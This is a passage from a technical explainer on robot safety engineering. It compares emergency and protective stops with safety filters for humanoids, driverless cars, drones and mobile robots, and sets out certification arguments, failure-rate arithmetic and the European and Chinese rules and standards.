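Lower thresholds make the monitor more cautious here, although the definition of *V* implies the opposite. The experiment probably applied the threshold to the estimated risk that a stop would fail rather than the chance that it would succeed.

Lowering the threshold from 0.53 to 0.47 reduces missed unsafe states from about 6% to 0.6% but raises false alarms from about 6% of safe states to 38%. Sun and colleagues link the most cautious setting to SIL 2, although accuracy on a set of test states is not a failure rate per hour. A robot that stopped at every alarm would probably get little done at that setting.

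The monitor also performed worse on floors with more grip than usual. In a separate simulation, raising the friction reduced the share of unsafe states it detected from 88.8% to 74.7%. Higher friction also made more states unsafe, so the unsafe states that the monitor missed rose from about 3.4% to 9.3% of all states. Changing the motor settings and joint damping had almost no effect, and lowering the friction had only a small one.

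This is the reverse of the wet-floor example, where too little grip caused the collision. Sun and colleagues explain that a foot normally slips slightly as the robot slows, which absorbs some of the robot's energy. With more grip, the foot stays in place and hard braking tips the robot over the foot's edge. Testing a humanoid only on slippery floors would miss this hazard.

### Driverless cars: where to stop

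A car doesn't fall over when it loses power, but it can still stop in a dangerous place. Sun and colleagues note that automotive safety already has an established concept of a minimal risk condition, such as an autonomous vehicle pulling over to the roadside. Pulling over requires the car to move again, which is safe only if the software's assessment of the situation is correct.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that a person was trapped. The taxi then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres.

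Stopping was the right response, and staying there would have been much safer than moving again. Pulling over after a minor side impact can protect the passengers and prevent another collision, but this car pulled over because its estimate of its own situation was wrong. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a crash.

A car that has hit something it can't identify should stay where it is until a person has checked, unless staying there poses an immediate danger such as a fire or an approaching train. If the car moves with someone underneath, severe injury is almost certain, whereas if it stays in its lane with nobody underneath, it blocks traffic and another vehicle might run into it.

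On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that some answers came late. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

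A short wait is sensible for one car that can't tell whether it has priority. But when many cars are waiting for answers from the same small staff, delays can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute. After 10 minutes there are 400 unanswered requests, and a car that sends a new one has to wait 20 minutes. By then, stationary cars may be blocking buses and fire engines.

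Moving on was probably the safer choice for most of the stopped cars, either by taking turns through the junction or by pulling over out of the way. The Cruise car needed to stay still because moving could injure a person it had failed to detect. A Waymo car with a clear view of the junction had less reason to wait, and each additional stopped car worsened the obstruction. A minimal risk condition that works for one car may therefore be a poor choice for a fleet when a single event affects all of its cars.

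### Drones: hover, land or fall

A multirotor drone depends on its motors even more than a humanoid does. Ignoring air resistance, a 1.5-kilogram drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 24 metres per second, with about 440 joules of kinetic energy.

Hovering is the closest a drone can come to standing still, and it gives the drone or its operator time to choose what to do next. But a drone can hover only until its battery runs low. A controlled descent from the same height at 3 metres per second takes 10 seconds and ends with the drone on the ground, where it no longer needs power to stay safe.

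Whether a drone with a fault should land at once depends on what is below it. Landing immediately is usually safer over an empty field, but over a crowd or a busy road it may be safer to fly on to clear ground, if the drone can still steer and has enough charge. A drone with six or eight rotors can often reach clear ground after losing one motor, whereas an ordinary quadcopter may start to spin or tumble.

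Cutting power can still be the best option when the flight controller has failed. If a drone is flying out of control towards a crowd, switching off its motors over empty ground may prevent a worse crash. A parachute works without the motors and makes the fall less dangerous, but it needs enough height to open.

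## What each design lets an engineer prove

An assessor will give little credit for a parachute on a drone or a safety filter on a robot arm unless the manufacturer can show that it works. Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended. They distinguish verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its requirements, from validation, which checks that the system meets its users' needs. A light curtain that responds within its rated 11 milliseconds passes verification, but the cell still fails validation if workers routinely walk round the end of the curtain.

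Engineers usually argue that an emergency stop keeps the probability of injury low. For a safety filter, they can give a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if a longer list of assumptions is true.

### The argument for a stop

Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell with a light curtain across the opening. The argument that the curtain protects people has three premises and a conclusion:

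1. The curtain detects anyone who approaches the arm, early enough for the arm to stop before they reach it.
2. The curtain, the safety controller and the contactors together fail dangerously no more often than a known PFH.
3. Once the arm has stopped, it can't hurt anyone.
4. The arm therefore injures people far less often than it would without the curtain.

The premise about the hardware has the best evidence, because an engineer can calculate the PFH from published failure rates. To support the premise about detection, the engineer measures the stopping time, calculates the minimum distance and looks for other ways into the cell. The premise that a stopped arm is harmless depends on the risk assessment, which has to cover whether the arm could trap someone or drop its load when it stops.

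For a factory arm, detection is usually the weakest premise, because the PFH doesn't include gaps in the fence. If someone squeezes through a gap once a year, the rate of undetected entries is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 100 times the highest failure rate that PL d allows. Replacing the PL d hardware with PL e hardware wouldn't prevent these entries.

The detection premise is even weaker for an emergency stop, because it depends on a person noticing the danger. For a humanoid, the premise that stopping removes the danger is doubtful, and the hardware premise is incomplete because nobody has established a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for the walking policy.

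None of the premises depends on how the nominal controller chooses its movements, so an engineer can retrain a policy without repeating most of the work. But if the new policy moves the arm faster, the arm takes longer to stop and the curtain may be too close. The argument still holds after retraining only if the engineer measured the stopping time at the highest speed the arm can reach, or if a separate safety function limits the speed.

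### The argument for a filter

A filter on a mobile robot needs more premises:

| Premise | Typical evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The list of harmful states is complete | Hazard analysis | Nobody considered a loose air hose |
| The model and its disturbance limits cover the real robot | Braking tests and physical reasoning | The floor is wet |
| The state estimate is accurate to within a stated error | Sensor tests | A rack hides a person |
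| The safe set is invariant | Mathematical proof or numerical calculation | The designer overlooked an actuator limit |
| The software matches the mathematics and meets its deadlines | Code review, testing and timing analysis | The command to brake arrives a cycle late |
| The sensors, computer and drives work | PFH calculation | A processor fails |

If every premise is true and the robot starts inside the safe set, it never reaches a harmful state, whatever the nominal controller commands. Testing could not establish this for a learned policy without a filter. But an engineer can prove only the premise about invariance mathematically. The others depend on measurement and judgement, as the premises for a stop do.

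Measurements rarely justify an absolute limit. Suppose an engineer tests a robot's brakes 100 times and the deceleration never falls below 5 metres per second squared. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 3% of future stops could fall short of that figure. The engineer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show that fewer than one stop in a million falls short. Engineers therefore choose a limit well below the values they measure and use the physics of tyres and brakes to argue that the robot will stay above it. A protective field needs similar evidence about braking.

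Even the mathematical premise can have gaps. For example, a simulated escape manoeuvre may be checked only at separate points, leaving the moments between them unchecked. Hobbs and colleagues consider point-by-point checks sufficient for most practical purposes, but an engineer who tells an assessor that the robot can never leave the safe set also has to bound what the robot could do between those points.

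When a robot works near people, the state estimate is usually the weakest premise of a safety proof. A light curtain has a specified resolution and response time, whereas the only accuracy figure for a neural network that locates people is often an average error. Hess and colleagues assume that the filter has perfect measurements of the robot's state and an exact description of which states are harmful. This lets them isolate the effect of disturbances, but their conclusions don't cover errors in perception.

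### What happens outside the stated limits

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate safely. Hess and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle in a crosswind. An engineer can take a worst-case approach and show that no wind up to a specified maximum leads to harm, or treat the wind as random and show that the probability of harm is acceptably low.

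The worst-case approach still needs an estimate of how likely conditions are to fall outside the domain. Suppose a filter is proved safe in winds of up to 20 metres per second, and the wind at the site exceeds this for one hour in 10,000. The proof does not cover that hour. The manufacturer has to show that stronger winds are rare enough to accept, or give the vehicle a way to detect them and reach a minimal risk condition. The standards for automated vehicles call for such a fallback when a vehicle approaches or leaves its domain.

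The limits on people's movements raise the same difficulty, since a manufacturer can't exclude running from the domain simply by writing that people should walk.

### Risk as a product of four factors

Hess and colleagues connect filters to industrial safety standards through a formula for risk:

risk = *R* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃

The manufacturer has to keep the product of these factors below an acceptance criterion, which depends on the industry's standards and regulations. The table explains each factor, with invented figures for a robot arm and examples of what could reduce that factor.

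| Factor | Meaning | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | How often the robot behaves hazardously | 0.01 per hour | A better-trained policy |
| *P*₁ | Probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, such as an arm swinging towards a person | 0.1 | A fence |
| *P*₂ | Probability that nothing brings the event under control | 0.5 | A stop or a safety filter |
| *P*₃ | Probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm | 0.2 | A limit on force or energy |

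With these figures, the robot causes severe harm at this rate:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁴ per hour

If the acceptance criterion is 10⁻⁷ per hour and nothing else changes, *P*₂ must fall from 0.5 to 0.0005. This means the safeguard may fail in at most one of every 2,000 critical events.

Hess and colleagues argue that a filter acts mainly on *P*₂, by making the system more controllable. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, controllability is the ability to prevent hazardous behaviour from causing harm, which includes detecting critical conditions and reaching a safe one. A filter prevents a dangerous command from causing harm while there is still time, but it doesn't stop a learned policy from issuing such commands or keep people out of the robot's way.

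By the same definition, a protective stop also affects controllability. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer a filter to a stop, but it helps to compare them. A design can also change more than one factor. SARA shield, for instance, limits the arm's energy, which makes contact less severe.

### Why the risk doesn't fall to zero

In theory, a filter could reduce *P*₂, and therefore the whole product, to zero. An engineer would need a certified safe set, along with complete knowledge and accurate measurement of the robot's possible states, its commands and every disturbance it might meet.

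Hess and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation. Some disturbances are unknown or change over time, sensors are noisy, and objects can block their view. Engineers often have to estimate the safe set from measurements, so its boundary is uncertain too. The survey says in one passage that the probability of losing control can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but later says only that a filter can reduce it. The more cautious statement fits real robots better.

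In the example, suppose the tracking system loses a person in one critical event out of 1,000, and the arm hits them whenever that happens. *P*₂ can't fall below about 0.001, which is twice the permitted value, even if the mathematics is perfect. The manufacturer would have to use a better sensor or reduce one of the other factors, for example by halving the number of times people come near the arm.

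### What certification of a filter might cost

Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter is generally simpler to verify than the controller it supervises, because an engineer can ignore the controller's goals and check only for safety. But Hess and colleagues warn that proving a safe set exists and is invariant can take as much effort as validating the controller itself, depending on how many state variables the robot has and how uncertain the model is.

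These views are compatible because the filter gets harder to verify as the robot becomes more complex, but not as the nominal controller does. For a cart that drives straight towards a wall, the safe set is a single inequality, so the filter is clearly the easier part to check. For a seven-joint arm working next to a moving person, the safe set could be harder to certify than a simple, predictable controller.

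The savings from a filter also depend on how often the policy and the hardware change. Suppose certifying the safe set costs as much as validating one version of the policy. If the manufacturer releases 12 versions a year, a filter could replace 12 full validations with one certification and 12 lighter checks. But a heavier gripper or different brakes would change the model of the robot used in the proof, so the manufacturer would have to revisit the proof even if the policy stayed the same.

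Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing because one proof can cover a whole class of situations. The inequality in the braking example covers every combination of speed and distance, whereas tests can only sample them. But a slope or a second moving obstacle would need its own analysis. The survey describes coverage of whole classes as still to be demonstrated and gives no measurement of how much work a filter saves.

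A filter still requires a hazard analysis, because an engineer can't calculate a safe set until someone has defined the operational domain and identified the dangerous events.

### Does 99% accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues make a much stronger claim about certification for PRISM, the neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely. They argue that detection and intervention with a reliability above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. In simulation, PRISM's most cautious setting correctly identified 99.38% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it doesn't follow that PRISM meets those requirements.

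IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, measures reliability in two ways. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. The SIL 2 range runs from 0.001 up to, but not including, 0.01, so PRISM's miss rate of 0.62% falls inside it and a rate of exactly 1% falls just outside. If the function has to act more often, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶.

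The table shows how many misses per hour these two rates would produce:

| How often the monitor has to detect an unsafe state | Misses per hour at 1% | Misses per hour at 0.62% |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Once a month | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once an hour | 0.01 | 0.0062 |
| Once a minute | 0.6 | 0.37 |

At one demand an hour, a 1% miss rate gives a dangerous failure rate 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Demands on PRISM would probably be more frequent than that, because the unsafe states occur mainly when the robot picks up or puts down an object. When Sun and colleagues sampled the simulated task evenly, about 28% of the states were unsafe.

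A more lenient calculation is to count a demand only when somebody triggers a stop. If stops come at random moments, 28% occur while the robot is in an unsafe state, and the monitor misses 0.62% of those cases, so about 1.7 stops in 1,000 occur in an undetected unsafe state. With one stop per eight-hour shift, that is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, still more than 200 times the limit.

The 99.38% figure also comes from simulation. PRISM missed 5.9% of unsafe states on recordings from the real robot, which would fall in the low-demand band for SIL 1. It missed 25% on a simulated floor with more grip, which is too many for any SIL.

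An engineer would also need about 300 independent unsafe cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of unsafe states. The recordings came from only five runs, and states a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent cases. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour with the same confidence would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about four months of continuous running for 1,000 robots.

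### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

More tests wouldn't solve the basic problem, which is that PFH describes random hardware faults, such as a relay that welds shut. An error in a neural network is a systematic fault, because the network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. Redundancy makes an emergency stop circuit reliable because two relays rarely fail together, but it gives no protection against a network's errors, since a second copy will miss exactly the same states.

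A SIL therefore also requires evidence about how engineers developed the system and sets requirements for its hardware. Even a monitor with a perfect test score would need this evidence, as would the computer that runs it.

The rating also has to cover the whole safety function, including the stop. If the monitor detects 99.38% of unsafe states but the fallback controller fails in 5% of the stops that follow, the function fails in about 5.6% of unsafe states, which is far too often for SIL 2.

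Engineers could still use a monitor based on Sun and colleagues' results to find which parts of a task make stopping dangerous, so that they can move a conveyor or change the fallback controller. The monitor could also add protection without a SIL, as long as no other part of the safety argument depends on it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger certain protective movements or let someone trigger them. Under both the regulation and ISO 13850, an emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards.

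These requirements fit a humanoid better than a rule to simply cut the power, because cutting the power could make the robot fall, which is an additional risk. A controlled kneel could count as a protective movement, but the manufacturer would have to show that the robot completes it reliably.

The regulation is stricter about safeguards that learn. According to a summary by the European Parliament, manufacturers can't rely on their own assessment for six categories of higher-risk products, which an independent body must assess. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

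This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of the safety functions. If a learned policy moves a factory arm and a conventional light curtain protects people, the policy doesn't perform a safety function, so it shouldn't bring the arm into this category. A learned monitor that triggers a stop might bring it in. The separation is harder to maintain in a humanoid, because a stop works only if the learned balancing policy keeps the robot upright.

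It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. It doesn't change during use, but its behaviour still comes from data, and nobody can review it as they would a written rule. A manufacturer who plans to rely on the term excluding such networks would be wise to confirm this with an assessor early.

In July 2026, the EU changed how these rules relate to its AI Act through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety policy, the amendment moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where the technical duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly. Machine makers should therefore not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

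The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postpones the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It doesn't delay the Machinery Regulation, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a French buyers' guide, confirms the January date.

### What the standards add

A regulation sets out what a machine must achieve, and standards describe accepted ways to achieve it. Standards such as ISO 10218:2025 are voluntary, and a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it says that ISO 10218:2025 will become mandatory for robots with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. But following an officially recognised standard gives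 a presumption that the product complies, so few manufacturers of ordinary robot arms will want to do without one.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) doesn't cover hazards that arise where the public or children could reach the robot, or hazards from lifting or carrying people. It also doesn't apply to robots made before its publication. An arm that meets the standard in a factory therefore needs a new safety argument in a shop or a care home.

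The standard sets requirements for particular safety functions, such as protective stops and speed limits. A manufacturer who wants to rely on a filter would probably have to present it as one or more of these functions and show that each reaches the required PL or SIL. This is a familiar task for a simple limit on speed or position, but it would be much harder for a filter that uses camera images to predict where people will go.

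Guidance on AI comes closer to describing a safety filter. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes an arrangement in which a monitor checks the output of a data-driven component and a separate backup system takes over when a safety condition fails. Hess and colleagues point out that this matches the structure of a switching safety filter. But the document only gives guidance and doesn't analyse how particular filters would meet functional safety requirements. ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

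Other standards support parts of the argument. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking a system), especially at higher SILs. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for supervisory logic that keeps an AI component within set limits. Neither specifies how large a safe set has to be or how accurately a camera must locate a person.

In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions through runtime assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted recovery function. Robot makers can use the same pattern to divide up a system, but the standard doesn't give them the evidence they need about people, because workers rarely reach in front of an aircraft.

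Assurance arguments can also be very demanding in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for the most serious failures of commercial aircraft. That is 1,000 times lower than the upper limit for SIL 2.

### Humanoids have a law before they have a standard

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for industrial robots that need active control to balance, won't be ready when the Machinery Regulation takes effect. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed it as a working draft in June 2025 in *ISO/WD 25785-1*. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. By June, ISO had opened the committee draft for consultation, but further rounds of comments and votes must follow before publication. Le Fil Robotique reported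 in September that no publication date had been announced.

The draft also leaves out many humanoids that people are likely to meet. It excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction only a human operator controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace. For service robots, a new edition of ISO 13482 had reached the final approval stage by June 2026.

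Until these standards appear, a manufacturer can sell a humanoid in Europe but has to use its own risk assessment to argue that the robot meets the law. Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line than as a service robot, so a buyer should decide where and near whom the robot will work before talking to suppliers.

China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids due to take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with an expert from one of the drafting organisations. The standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also set minimum performance levels, such as updating the robot's measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and grasping a rigid object with one arm in at least 90% of attempts.

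These figures make robots easier to compare, but most measure how well a robot works rather than how often it hurts someone. A robot that drops one object in ten could meet the grasping requirement. The speed limit does reduce the danger of a collision, since a 66-kilogram humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has only about 8 joules of kinetic energy. But if the same robot falls over, it can release about 580 joules, however slowly it was walking.

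## Combining a safety filter with certified stops

Manufacturers know how to certify a protective stop for a wheeled robot, but there is no standard yet for certifying a filter that predicts where people will walk. A robot can have both, so that the filter handles everyday encounters without halting the work and the stop takes over when the filter gets something wrong.

### What each layer may override

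An assurance argument takes credit for a layer if it relies on that layer to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. In a layered design, the parts relate to each other as follows:

| Layer | What it may override | What it must not depend on | Credit in the assurance argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | Nothing | No restriction | None |
| Safety filter | The nominal controller's commands | Correct behaviour by the nominal controller | Disputed |
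| Protective stop | The nominal controller and the filter | Either of them, or the computer they run on | Full, as the main protection |
| Emergency stop | Everything else, including an automatic restart | Any other layer, or the sensors that trigger the protective stop | As a backup only |

The filter may trigger a stop, but it must never be able to cancel one. The stops override the filter because they are simple enough to certify.

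MiR's *Safety functions overview* gives reliability figures for the credited functions of a mobile robot. Those below are all rated PL d.

| Function | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures | How the robot resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,060 years | Someone releases the buttons and presses Restart |
| Field switching, which selects a protective field to suit the speed | 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 280 years | Runs continuously |
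| Personnel detection, which stops the robot | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ | 155 years | Automatically, once the field has been clear for 2 seconds |
| Speed monitor, active when the fields are off | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 years | Someone presses Restart |

A moving robot needs both field switching and personnel detection to protect someone. Their probabilities of dangerous failure per hour add up to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the limit for PL d. The true total is probably lower, because both figures may include the same safety controller.

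The robot also has 3D cameras and proximity sensors, but MiR's *General safety precautions* warn that only the laser scanners are safety-rated. The scanners can miss forklift forks and empty pallets, which may lie outside the plane they scan. A filter that uses the cameras could prevent some of these collisions, even if the safety assessment doesn't count it as reducing risk.

Ding and colleagues do this with their humanoid. Its onboard laser sensor stops it for obstacles, but they leave this function out of the certified argument because they haven't established its performance level or independence. The robot maker ABB similarly separates the main safety systems of its mobile robots, such as scanners and emergency stop buttons, from additional ones such as bumpers and warning lights.

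### A mobile robot with a filter and a protective field

Consider a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Its protective field has this length in metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second:

*L*(*v*) = 0.2*v* + *v*²/6 + 0.2

The first term is the distance the robot travels in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The second is its braking distance at 3 metres per second squared. The last is a fixed margin, which has to cover the scanner's measuring error.

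| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Margin | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.375 m | 0.20 m | 0.875 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.17 m | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.34 m |

The filter uses the same relationship in reverse. Given the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, it calculates the speed at which the field would just reach that obstacle:

*v* = √(6*d* − 0.84) − 0.6

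*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) reverses its own verified safety condition in the same way, so that a robot can adapt its top speed to the space around it.

Suppose the filter keeps every obstacle at least 10 centimetres beyond the field, so that small measurement errors don't trigger the stop. The robot must pass a 4-metre row of parked trolleys that is 0.6 metres to one side. For simplicity, assume the field extends equally far in every direction. The filter subtracts the 10-centimetre margin from the 0.6 metres and uses *d* = 0.5, which gives a speed limit of 0.87 metres per second. At that speed the field ends 10 centimetres short of the trolleys, and the robot drives past without stopping.

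Without the filter, the robot arrives at 1.5 metres per second and stops when its field reaches the first trolley. At a standstill the field is only 0.2 metres long, so it no longer reaches the trolley, and the robot sets off again after two seconds. The field grows as the robot speeds up. At 1.06 metres per second it reaches the trolleys again, and the robot stops a second time.

These stops cause long delays because a loaded robot speeds up slowly. MiR (2024) gives an acceleration limit of 0.3 metres per second squared for its MiR250 model at full load. With that limit, the two stops delay the delivery robot by about 9 seconds compared with driving past at full speed. The filter delays it by about 3 seconds, even if it slows the robot just as gently.

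To do this, the filter has to respond to obstacles well beyond the field. If it responded only when an obstacle straight ahead reached its limit, the robot would have to brake from full speed at 2.1 metres per second squared, which might shift the load. Stopping from full speed at 0.3 metres per second squared takes 3.75 metres.

### What happens when the filter fails

Suppose the filter's program hangs and passes every command unchanged while the robot drives straight at a trolley at 1.5 metres per second. The scanner detects the trolley 0.875 metres away. The robot travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.375 metres while braking, so it stops 0.2 metres from the trolley.

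A filter that speeds the robot up by mistake has much the same result. If the trolley is 0.5 metres away, the field reaches it as soon as the robot exceeds 0.87 metres per second. The robot needs 0.3 metres to stop from that speed, which again leaves about 0.2 metres. In both cases the failure delays the robot, but the robot hits nothing.

The field gives less protection to someone walking towards the robot, because *L*(*v*) has no term for the person's movement. If a person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second and doesn't step aside, the robot will still be moving at about 1.2 metres per second when they collide. Adding an allowance for the person's movement, like the one in the separation formulas, would lengthen the field from 0.875 to 2.0 metres. A site might keep the short field because a working filter could slow the robot early when a person approaches, but it would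 then be relying on the filter for safety, even if its assurance argument assumes otherwise.

A filter failure can also go unnoticed, because the robot keeps working but stops more often. A log of protective stops would reveal it. If a robot that usually stops twice a shift stops 30 times, someone should check the filter.

When a filter works well, the robot rarely has to brake hard, so a fault in the brakes can go unnoticed. If wear reduced the robot's deceleration from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, a stop from full speed would take 0.86 metres and end about 1 centimetre from the trolley. MiR promises a stop within the field only if the load and the grip of the floor are within specification. Regular test stops at full speed and full load would show whether the field is still long enough.

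### How one layer can defeat another

**Shared sensors.** Suppose the filter misses one obstacle in 100, and hardware faults disable the protective stop in one encounter in 100,000. If these failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million encounters. But if one in 100 of the filter's misses involves a glass door that the stop's scanner also misses, both fail about once in 10,000 encounters. The filter can use the scanner's data, but it should also have a different type of sensor.

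Speed sensors are easier to overlook. MiR's robots select their protective field based on the speed their motor encoders measure. If the delivery robot's encoders reported 0.5 metres per second when the true speed was 1.5, the field would be 0.34 metres long. The robot would travel 0.3 metres before it started to brake, and would hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. A safety filter that relied on the same encoders would not detect the error.

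**Shared computers and power.** If the filter and the stop run on one computer, a single crash can disable both. The humanoid in Ding and colleagues' cell has a similar weakness. Losing power is less of a problem for a wheeled robot if its brakes need power to stay open. MiR's robots, for example, have spring-applied brakes that close when they lose power.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two software checks for failures like these. One detects a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows a component is still running. The other rejects data outside a reasonable range. In their F-16 example, a failed navigation sensor must not cause the collision-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

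A safety filter that steers during a stop can take the robot off the path its protective field covers, which is the path it was on when the stop began. If the filter steers the delivery robot into a turn with a radius of 1 metre, the robot ends up 22 centimetres to one side of that path, possibly outside the area the scanner was checking. Turning also uses some of the tyres' grip, leaving less for braking. MiR's fields bend in the direction the robot is turning, so the safest rule for such a robot is to brake while keeping the steering angle it had when the stop began.

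*NavGPT-3* (2026) describes software that controls navigating robots and gives protective stops priority over the safety filter. While a protective-stop flag is set, the last stage before the motors sends only the stop command. It passes on the filter's output only when the flag is clear and a current task has permission to move. A certified stop still has to act on the drives separately, because a fault in this software could break the priority rule.

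Two filters can also conflict with each other. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground could climb into another's path. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance, so that it can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both kinds of collision.

**A stop can interrupt an avoidance move.** Suppose the filter steers the robot around a box that has fallen off a shelf, and the robot passes so close that the box enters its protective field. The stop triggers halfway through the swerve, the wheels lock, and the robot can no longer steer, so it slides towards the box. Even if it misses, it may block the aisle.

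A filter should therefore start a manoeuvre only if a protective stop at any point during it would also be safe. The filter in the example meets this condition for stationary obstacles, because it always keeps the robot farther from them than its stopping distance. A filter that relied on steering past obstacles at a shorter distance would not meet the condition.

**Automatic restart into a changed scene.** A person who stopped the robot may walk away and leave a ladder across its route, above or below the plane of the scanner. Two seconds later the scanner's field is clear and the robot resumes its previous command. *NavGPT-3* gives each permission to move a version number, and the software issues every command with the number of the current permission. A stop can revoke the permission, which invalidates any queued commands that carry its number. To move again, the robot needs the stop cleared,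 a fresh measurement of its surroundings and a new permission.

### Should the assurance argument credit the filter?

Some engineers keep the filter outside the assurance argument and use it only to reduce the number of stops. The fields keep their full size, and the manufacturer can update the filter as often as it likes, as long as no fault in the filter can interfere with the stop. The engineers still have to show in the argument that the filter doesn't create new dangers, such as a sudden swerve.

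The objection to this approach is that large protective fields restrict where the robot can go, even if its filter never makes a mistake. MiR specifies a corridor 1,450 millimetres wide for the MiR250 with default settings, but 900 millimetres is enough with a smaller footprint and the protective fields muted (temporarily switched off). Many warehouse aisles fall between those widths, and a certified filter could let a robot use them with smaller fields.

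But a filter can't shorten the braking distance. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot needs 0.675 metres to stop, so the field ahead has to be at least that long. Crediting the filter helps mainly at the sides, where it could guarantee that the robot won't turn towards the trolleys, or in tight spaces, where it could guarantee a low speed. As with the faulty encoders, if the field is 0.34 metres long because the filter is supposed to limit the robot to 0.5 metres per second, and the filter lets it reach 1.5, the stop comes far too late. Any guarantee used to shrink the field therefore needs the same performance level as the stop.

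| | Uncredited filter | Credited filter |
|---|---|---|
| Protective fields | Full size | Smaller where the filter's guarantee allows it |
| If the filter fails | The robot stops more often | Someone may be hurt |
| Main cost | Lost time and floor space | Safety-rated sensors and computers, a proof, and a new assessment when the filter changes |
| Best suited to | Wheeled robots and factory arms that can stop safely, especially if their software changes often | Large fleets of identical robots in tight spaces, and machines that can't stop safely |

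The time saved depends on the size of the fleet. If a credited filter let the delivery robot pass the trolleys at full speed, it would save about 3 seconds each time. With 200 such encounters a day, one robot would save 10 minutes, which would hardly justify the cost of a certification project. A fleet of 200 robots would save more than 30 hours of robot time a day.

For most wheeled robots, the best option looks like a compromise between the two extremes, in which the manufacturer certifies a simple speed limit and claims no safety credit for the more complicated filter. MiR's speed monitor, for example, cuts the power and applies the brakes if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second while the fields are muted. The drawback is that at this speed the robot takes 67 seconds to travel down a 20-metre aisle, instead of 13.

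Simple rules are also easier to get approved. In the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot's speed falls linearly from full speed at the edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. They found this rule sufficient, and a safety assessor could follow it during acceptance testing.

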